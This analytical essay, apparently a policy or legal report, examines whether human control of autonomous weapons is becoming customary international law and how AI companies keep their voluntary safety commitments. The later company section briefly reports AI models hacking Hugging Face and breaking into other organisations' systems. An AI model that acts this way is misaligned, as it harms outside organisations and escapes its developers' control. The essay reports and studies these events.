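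American practice may soon become more uniform. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. Under an internal memo of 30 November 2026, it is meant to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). The plan shows that the United States expects to rely heavily on such weapons, but not how much control their operators will have. But a single command could standardise training and procedures, and on Bode and Huelss's theory, a working standard of control would form in such routines.

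### Does approving an attack mean controlling it?

Governments and manufacturers often answer concerns about autonomy by pointing out that a human approves each attack. Bode and Watts argue that this approval amounts to control only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around the target, and can question the system's output instead of just trusting it. Operators also need a way to stop the attack.

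The 20-second check the officers described would fail at least the third condition, since confirming that a target is male can't show that he is the wrong man. A pilot in Ukraine who locks on to a tank may meet all three conditions before letting go of the controls. So a person who approves a proposal at the end of the process can have less control than one who chooses a target and then loses contact with the drone.

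How often operators reject the software's proposals can be a misleading measure of their control. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong. A careful team rejects 80 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 20 of the 900 right ones. A careless team rejects one proposal in ten at random, including 10 of the wrong ones. Both teams reject 100 proposals, but the careful team approves 20 wrong targets and the careless team approves 90. To tell the teams apart, an army would have to know which proposals were wrong. It could, for example, plant false ones in exercises and count how many the operators catch.

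Human approval can serve a purpose even when it doesn't give the person control. Bode notes that the debate has given the human several jobs, including correcting the machine's errors, slowing decisions down and ensuring that someone is accountable. A signature may help a court hold someone responsible, even if that person had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake. Governments that promise a human "in the loop" often don't make clear which of these jobs they mean.

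The reason the operator has so little time also matters. A ship's crew has seconds because a missile is about to hit the ship, but an army working through a list of suspected militants usually has more choice about how long to spend. Checking 10,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 56 hours, while half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or 100 hours for each of 50 analysts. That is a lot of work, but an army could do it by assigning more people or attacking fewer targets. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that creates the time pressure itself can't use it as an excuse for not taking the precautions that the law of war requires. This is persuasive when an attack can wait, but less so when the target is a rocket crew about to fire.

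States' tolerance of quick approval in air defence is therefore poor evidence that they accept it for lists of people. Evidence that they do would have to come from how they respond when such quick checks are exposed. Israel responded by insisting that its analysts verify each target, and did not argue that 20 seconds was enough. Like STM's denial, this response supports the declared rule, regardless of what officers did in practice.

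### Can automation improve compliance?

The United States has argued at the UN that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians by making force more accurate and helping weapons do what commanders intend. Russia has made a similar case, adding that autonomous weapons would be free of operators' errors. If they are right, a rule requiring human control could sometimes lead to more deaths.

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 is some evidence for them. The American cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed the airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew came to believe that it was a fighter descending to attack the ship. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing. Better use of Aegis's data might have saved the passengers, but the crew was also struggling to interpret a complex system under pressure, which is the problem that Bode and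 Watts describe.

Some technology clearly gives operators more control. An upgrade to the Crotale system added an infrared camera, which lets operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone when the radar screen shows only a mark. Decision-support software could similarly draw attention to a school near a target. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that such software may help commanders if they understand its limits.

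Accuracy protects civilians only if the attacker has chosen a lawful target. In July 2022, Russia said it had struck a meeting of Ukrainian officers in Vinnytsia with "high-precision" missiles. According to Bode and colleagues, the missiles hit a residential area and killed more than 20 people.

An increase in the number of strikes can also cancel out a gain in accuracy. If software halves the share of mistaken strikes from 10% to 5%, but lets an army carry out 400 strikes instead of 100, the number of mistaken strikes rises from 10 to 20. The extra strikes might still be lawful and might shorten the war, so this doesn't refute the argument for automation. But an army that claims both greater precision and a much faster campaign needs to show that the gain in precision outweighs the effect of the faster pace.

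Human Rights Watch adds that armed forces are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them, and that a test in one conflict may be a poor guide to how they perform in another. It calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI. That would also rule out systems that make fewer mistakes than people do, so the case for it depends partly on how accurate the alternatives to AI are. Armed forces are best placed to find out. They could give the same past cases to analysts with and without the software, allow both groups the time they would have in a real campaign, and publish how many civilians each group put on the target list.

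## Whether governments treat limits on military AI as law

In response to the reports about Lavender, the Israeli military said that analysts had to check whether each target met the requirements of international law, but it did not say that international law requires a person to do the checking. Many governments leave the same point open, so an observer has to read their statements closely to learn whether they regard human control as a legal requirement.

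A government may say that existing law requires a limit on military AI, that the limit is good policy, or that states need new law to impose it. A driver could similarly say that the law forbids going above 65, that 60 is a sensible speed in the rain, or that the state should lower the speed limit to 55.

Only the claim about existing law is direct evidence of *opinio juris* (acceptance as law). A call for new law can even count against a present custom, because it implies that the conduct is still legal. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. Large majorities in the General Assembly had repeatedly asked states to conclude a convention banning any use of these weapons. The judges thought the votes showed a widespread desire for a ban, but found that no specific customary ban had emerged, because a number of states still relied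 on nuclear deterrence.

A call for a treaty doesn't always imply a gap in the law. In 1946 the UN General Assembly affirmed that genocide was a crime under international law and, in the same resolution, asked for a draft convention on it. So the observer also has to check whether a government that wants a treaty thinks the conduct is already illegal.

### Promises that go beyond the law

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. The endorsing states treat compliance with international law as an obligation. But they wrote only that the declaration's specific measures, such as training operators and being able to switch a system off, "should be implemented". The obligation is a very general statement of existing law, and the specific measures are policy.

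Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared the declaration with six other sets of principles, including those of NATO, Britain and Singapore. None of them is legally binding. Some principles overlap with the law, but others go well beyond it. For example, the law of war doesn't protect soldiers from their own side's mistakes, so software that keeps causing friendly fire might not break that law. It would be a problem under the American and NATO principles, which call for the ability to detect unintended behaviour and shut a system down. British forces must identify everyone an AI system affects, including the targets of an attack, and assess its impact on each group. So a government that follows such a principle is not necessarily obeying a law.

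About 60 states have endorsed the Political Declaration, but Russia and China have not. About as many supported the texts from the first two summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The United States and China both backed the first text, in The Hague, but China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, Reuters reported, and the United States and China declined. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

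A refusal to sign a non-binding text suggests that support for even voluntary rules has weakened among the states with the most advanced military AI, which makes it harder to argue that those rules are becoming customary law. But it doesn't show that the government refusing to sign feels legally free to do the opposite of what the text says.

### The American directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires the designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The directive exempts some systems that an operator supervises, such as those that defend ships and bases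 from missiles, but only if they attack objects rather than people.

The directive also separates law from policy. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review but not the legal review, in which lawyers check whether a weapon is lawful. The Pentagon evidently regards the senior review as a voluntary safeguard.

States conduct legal reviews of new weapons for different reasons. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) explains that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, obliges its parties to conduct them. Other states may do so because of national policy, or because they think their general duty to implement the law of war requires it. The United States is not a party to the protocol, so a German review and an American one could look identical even though only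 Germany has this treaty duty. There is little public information about how states carry out their reviews.

American officials present the directive as a national achievement. The United States' *Explanation of vote* on a 2025 UN resolution about military AI calls the country the "gold standard" for the use of AI and says its military was the first to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. It does not say that international law required the policy or that other armed forces had to adopt one. This is good evidence of an American rule, but very little evidence that the United States regards the rule as international law.

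### What the votes at the United Nations show

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on resolutions before the full Assembly does. Its votes on autonomous weapons have been lopsided, according to Human Rights Watch (2024) and Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025) gives the results for two related resolutions.

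| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |

The full Assembly later adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Support was about the same in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

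A resolution cannot create customary law by itself, but the votes and the reasons behind them can be evidence of what states accept as law. In the UN General Assembly draft of the 2025 resolution, the sponsors affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, and that states must not use any weapon that they cannot use in compliance with the law of war. These are claims about existing law, but they hold for any weapon, not only autonomous ones. The sponsors also stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force", without saying what that role is or whether the law requires it. They called on states to complete the elements of a new instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

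A government could therefore vote for this text because it thinks the law already requires human control, because it thinks the law doesn't but should, or only because it wants the talks to continue. So even 164 votes for it can't establish a specific legal rule on human control.

Explanations of vote are more useful. In the debate on 1 November 2023 (UN General Assembly, 2023), Russia said that international law "fully applies" to autonomous weapons and does not need updating. It opposed any binding instrument or moratorium. The United States voted for that year's resolution but said that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, because states could not responsibly do so until they had clarified how the existing law of war applies to these weapons. It preferred draft articles that it had written with six allies, which were meant to provide that clarification.

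Votes against the resolution and abstentions are just as hard to interpret without such explanations. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the 2023 resolution, and China, Israel and Iran were among those that abstained, according to Computer Weekly. Iran said it abstained because the resolution didn't define the weapons clearly, brought human rights into a disarmament text, and referred to a meeting that had excluded some states. None of these objections was that states may let machines choose their targets.

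Egypt came closer to stating a rule when it said that algorithms must never be in full control of decisions to harm or kill people. But "must" can express a moral demand as well as a legal one. The statement would have been much better evidence of custom if Egypt had added that giving algorithms such control would breach the law of war.

The United States also changed its vote on military AI in general, supporting a resolution in 2024 but opposing a similar one in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. It objected that the 2025 resolution might lead to centralised global control of AI, which it said would violate national sovereignty. The objection was to the UN's role rather than to any particular limit on weapons, so the changed vote is poor evidence that the American view of the law of war had changed.

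### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. Discussions began in 2014. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of using this rule to prevent progress.

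In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. On 21 November, at the end of a review conference, they gave a group of government experts two years to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it will be legally binding only after the experts finish drafting it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

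The United States favoured voluntary norms over an immediate treaty. Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law governs these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots slightly overstates support in its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, because JURIST explains that the count includes states that were only open to negotiating.

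The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Both camps weakened the case for a specific customary ban. Russia said the general law was enough and did not suggest that it banned autonomous weapons. Most governments at the conference said the existing law of war was not designed for automated targeting, which implies that some of this targeting is unregulated. The camps disagree about whether states need a new rule, but hardly any government in either camp seems to claim that a specific ban already exists.

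The wording of the new instrument could change this. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), a draft from May 2025 would prohibit autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects the operators can't anticipate or control as the law of war requires. These prohibitions largely restate existing law. If governments say so when they adopt the text, even a non-binding instrument would be evidence of customary law, but if they call the prohibitions new commitments, that would be evidence that no such rule existed before.

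### Does the use of existing weapons rule out a ban?

In *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that customary law did not ban autonomous weapons. Crootof defined such a weapon as one that can independently select and engage targets, based on information it gathers and constraints people programmed in advance. Under this definition, many states already had autonomous weapons, including air defence systems. States used these weapons openly, and other governments generally accepted this. A customary ban would require states to refrain from using them because they thought the law forbade it.

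This argument succeeds against the claim that existing law bans every autonomous weapon. Governments defend some of these weapons, such as Phalanx and similar systems, as proper, and even campaigners tolerate a few. The later UN votes don't undermine the argument, because the states that voted for the resolutions did not declare autonomous weapons illegal, and their calls for a new instrument suggest that most of them see no general ban in present law.

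But the argument can't show that states accept every use of autonomous weapons. Governments rarely have a reason to protest against another state's gun that shoots down missiles over the sea, so their silence about it doesn't imply that they accept a drone that searches a city for people to attack. Colombia's argument in the Asylum case failed for a similar reason. The accepted practice that Crootof relied on is compatible with a narrower ban on weapons that select people as targets, although someone would still have to prove that such a ban exists.

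The resolutions can help prevent a customary right to use autonomous weapons from forming, even though they don't create a ban. Since 2023, more than 150 states have expressed concern about these weapons in each year's vote, so a government that starts using them against people will find it hard to argue later that other states silently agreed.

### Does the law of war already require human control?

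A government can also argue that the law already requires human control because armies can't obey the general rules of war without it. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Under Additional Protocol I, armed forces must also take "constant care" to spare civilians. A commander who doesn't understand what a weapon will do, or can't limit its effects, can hardly meet these duties.

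Liivoja accepts much of this reasoning but concludes that it leads to a modest rule. The law of war requires a high level of control over the use of force, but it doesn't specify how much a person must intervene to achieve that control. Liivoja argues that people and states must exercise as much control and judgment as they need to comply with their legal obligations. The amount depends on the weapon and the surroundings. A crew that switches on an automatic gun in empty waters may have exercised enough control before the first missile appears. Using the same settings near a busy airport would probably be unlawful, because the gun could misidentify an airliner as a threat.

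This is a stronger legal position than one based on the UN votes, because the general rules already bind Russia and the United States, and both acknowledge this. It also fits Crootof's argument, since the law can permit autonomous weapons as a class while forbidding many ways of using them.

But under this argument, human control is a way to comply with the law, not a separate requirement. If software someday distinguished soldiers from civilians better than people could, an army might comply with very little human involvement. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, needs a different legal basis for that view.

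Some campaigners find a legal basis for a ban in the Martens clause, which has been in treaties on the law of war since 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. In 2023 Russia rejected the idea that these principles could be the "absolute and sole condition" for restricting a type of weapon. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only helps to interpret other rules. It is therefore weak support for a ban unless many more governments say that it can prohibit a weapon by itself.

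### What a persistent objector would have to do

If a customary rule on human control did form, a state that opposed it might be exempt from it as a persistent objector. Under the International Law Commission's Conclusion 15, the state must object clearly while the rule is still forming, make its objection known to other states and maintain it persistently. It remains exempt only while it keeps objecting. A state that starts objecting after the rule has formed is bound by it.

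In the 1951 case about Norwegian fishing waters, Britain argued that the closing line across a bay could be no longer than ten miles. The International Court of Justice found that this was not a general rule of law. It added that the rule would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast.

Russia has come closer to meeting these conditions than the United States, because it has objected openly and repeatedly to a binding treaty. But a state can oppose a treaty and still accept a customary rule with the same content, so Russia would have to say that it does not accept a legal duty, for example, to have a human decide on every attack on a person. It would then have to repeat this whenever other states asserted the duty in a setting that called for a response, such as a conference that Russia attended, and avoid endorsing the duty elsewhere.

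The American objection in 2025 concerned UN control over AI, and would be too vague for this purpose because the United States would have to name the rule it rejects. Its votes for earlier resolutions would not necessarily prevent it from doing so, since those texts did not state a specific rule on human control.

Neither state could use this exception to escape the general rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians or taking precautions, because those rules are already law. If those rules imply a certain amount of human control, it is too late to object to that either. Russia and the United States would need the exception for a new rule on autonomous weapons only if the rule formed despite their opposition. They are probably among the states specially affected by any such rule, so their opposition could stop a custom from forming at all.

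### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made much clearer promises about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using them. Britain promised that year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. In a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the two countries and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use these weapons, according to the White House.

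"A person decides whether to launch" stands out more clearly as a limit than "appropriate levels of human judgment", so rivals could more easily settle on it. The promise about informing the decision is less definite. Even if the president alone gave the order to respond, software that filters radar data could lead the president to believe that missiles were coming.

These are statements of policy. The three Western governments described their commitment as consistent with long-standing policy, and Biden and Xi affirmed a need rather than a legal duty. In 2025 the United States also voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Klare reports that the resolution called on nuclear-armed states to keep their nuclear weapons under ultimate human control. The United States had already made a similar promise, so its vote suggests that it is willing to announce such a rule but doesn't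 want the UN to supervise it.

Outsiders can hardly check whether governments keep these promises. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. The Western public learned of it only in the 1990s. By most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would still have had to launch the missiles, but other governments could not have confirmed this.

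Self-interest makes the promises more believable despite this secrecy. Few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war without them, so a state may gain nothing by cheating and may hold back even if nobody could detect a breach. For the same reason, restraint would be poor evidence of a rule. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike would be most tempted to cheat, because automated retaliation might deter the attack.

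## AI companies' safety promises and their conduct

AI companies' promises to publish safety reports are fairly easy to check. Anyone can see when a company releases a model and whether it publishes a report that day, whereas outsiders can't see inside a nuclear command system. It is harder to find out how carefully a company tested the model, and harder still to know whether it would stop if it found something dangerous. Companies' conduct can't create customary international law, but it can show what they expect of one another, and national law can make some of those expectations binding.

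### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nine more companies signed over the next year. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do and how safe they were. The first seven companies limited these promises to models more powerful than any then available.

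At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, so two companies could behave very differently and both keep this promise.

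The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page text sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluations and independent board-level supervision. President Trump praised the companies' "self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", which would make it a declared norm rather than a law.

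### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

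The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

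These scores measure what companies have documented. A company that kept 80% of its promises and published evidence for two thirds of those would score 53%, the same as one that kept 53% and documented them all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. The problem is greatest for security, since a company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief.

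High scores can also be misleading. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. A company that wants customers will describe what its product can do whether or not it has promised the White House to do so.

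The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the promises may have described these companies' conduct more than they changed it. To find out, an observer would need to know what each company did before it signed.

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice from every framework would have scored 52%, so the companies had not yet agreed on a common standard, even in their written commitments.

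The most useful comparison from 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), relied on private evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to records of the models' raw reasoning. It was assessing the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally, so its findings can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores. But METR could examine models that the public had never seen, which a study of published documents can't do.

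### Late and missing reports

Companies usually publish a system card or model card with a major release, describing the model's abilities and the results of safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published its model card three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would report on the model once it became generally available, although members of the public were already using it. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not among the most capable, or "frontier", models.

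In their explanations, both companies accepted that a company should report on its important models. Google disagreed with its critics about what counts as a release, while OpenAI disagreed about which models need a report. Like a government that pleads self-defence, they supported the rule while narrowing it. OpenAI had the better excuse, because the 2023 promise covered only models that went beyond the existing frontier. Google's excuse does more damage to the rule, because a company can call almost any new model experimental for its first few weeks, when the public most needs the report.

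xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card six weeks later. Researchers at rival companies criticised it openly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless and a departure from the industry's best practices. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's approach to safety irresponsible, and insisted that he was not saying so because he worked for a competitor.

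xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, so these critics held it to a standard it had never promised the White House to meet. That makes the episode better evidence of a norm among the labs than any number of reports published on time. The evidence still has limits, because the critics were individual employees and their companies stood to gain from xAI's embarrassment. Nor does the late model card show that criticism worked. European rules for general AI models had begun to apply on 2 August, and xAI may have been responding to those.

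### Testing before release

Major companies routinely test their models before releasing them, but neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul ones set a minimum time for testing. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. That could be true, but a few days of testing would satisfy the commitments either way. As with a 20-second check of a military target, outsiders can confirm that the testing took place without learning whether it could have caught a mistake.

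Testing before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The next month, OpenAI reported that it could have prevented this by reacting sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its release.

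A company can keep its promise to test before release and still cause harm with a model it hasn't released. Companies made these promises when the main worry was what customers would do with a model. They now use their own models for much of their work before releasing them, so a rule tied to the release date leaves out a growing share of the risk.

### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

A company breaks its safety framework if it does something the current version forbids, but it can avoid a breach by changing the framework first. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three have revised theirs several times.

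Companies sometimes revise a safety promise just before it would become inconvenient. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under a stricter set of safeguards, Anthropic amended its framework so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic did this openly and may have had sound technical reasons. But a promise doesn't restrain a company much if the company can rewrite it a week before it applies, though the company does have to admit the change.

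Several frameworks also let a company relax if its rivals do:

- Anthropic's October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.
- OpenAI's April 2025 version lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival.
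- Google DeepMind's 2025 version treats some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too.

In Bicchieri's terms, these companies have said in writing that they are conditional followers, who will accept the burden of a safeguard if enough of the others do. This makes the norm fragile, because one careless company can give all the others permission to relax, but it isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. A company may also misjudge a rival whose safeguards it can't see. OpenAI's conditions reduce that danger, since an announcement lets outsiders check whether the rival did what OpenAI says it did.

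Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its earlier framework had committed it not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. The new framework made a narrower promise to delay if Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that a unilateral pause would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Anthropic rewrote its promise rather than breaking it, but the change is still strong evidence about the rule in practice, because the company that had invented the promise to stop gave it up as models approached the point where it might have to keep it.

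OpenAI's Astra model is the clearest recent test of whether a company follows its own safety threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly soon, but to limit its most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required it to halt development when a model reached the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI broke a promise depends on which version of the framework was in force and whether it had specified such safeguards in time.

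So far, companies have treated thresholds mainly as a reason to add safeguards. Observers can't conclude from this that no company would ever stop, because a company that abandoned a dangerous model might never mention it. Observers would then miss its restraint, just as they would miss a commander's secret order to hold fire.

### Rules that no text required

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its GPT-2 language model for nine months because it feared misuse. Many researchers mocked the decision, and few developers imitated it. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic said its safety framework did not require the restriction. OpenAI soon offered vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, and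 later limited Astra's strongest abilities in a similar way.

Rivals have gone from ridiculing restricted release to copying it. The copying is limited evidence of a norm, because companies may have their own reasons to restrict a model. A very large model is expensive to run, and an exclusive one attracts attention from investors. Much stronger evidence would be a company keeping a model restricted after a rival had released an equally capable one to everybody, or labs condemning a rival for such a release.

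A second unwritten rule may concern dangerous discoveries. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms.

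Anthropic had acted differently a few months earlier, in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described its attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The two cases suggest a rule that a company publishes a weakness if nobody depends on the system, and tells the government first if people do.

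The rule has a clear precedent in security research, where researchers have long told software makers about flaws privately and given them time to prepare a fix before publishing. Nobody owns a mathematical method the way a company owns its software, so the government is a natural substitute for the software maker. But two discoveries are very few, and they aren't independent examples because the companies consulted the same officials. Self-interest would also explain the secrecy, since a company that published a way to break the internet's encryption could expect lawsuits and perhaps prosecution.

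The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects to the practice of telling the government first, on the grounds that only two labs and the officials they consult are coming to know where cryptography fails. The companies did not say that other governments had a claim to be told first or at the same time. A European or Chinese lab that made such a discovery would probably take "tell the government first" to mean a different government, and the apparent agreement among American companies might not extend to anyone else.

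### How conduct becomes visible

Most of the evidence on company safety comes from documents the companies write themselves. Leaks and staff complaints partly correct these accounts. In May 2024, for example, *Vox* reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems, as Basu noted.

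Silence from staff used to be poor evidence that nothing was wrong, because some of them had a financial reason to keep quiet. Leaks are biased toward bad news, since employees seldom leak that a safety review went smoothly.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company could provide evidence more steadily. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would have such evaluators check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same promise on 12 September, though OpenAI has been slower to act on it than to make it. The accord at the end of the month included a pledge by all six signatories to use outside evaluators.

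Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

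For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete.

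Inside access also exposes careful wording in public statements. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was not false, but few readers would have guessed the number was so close to two.

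Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR discloses these ties, which are a good reason to be cautious about its favourable findings but less reason to doubt its unfavourable ones. It has published some unfavourable findings, including that a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The point about withdrawal is harder to answer, because Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and can end it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiner.

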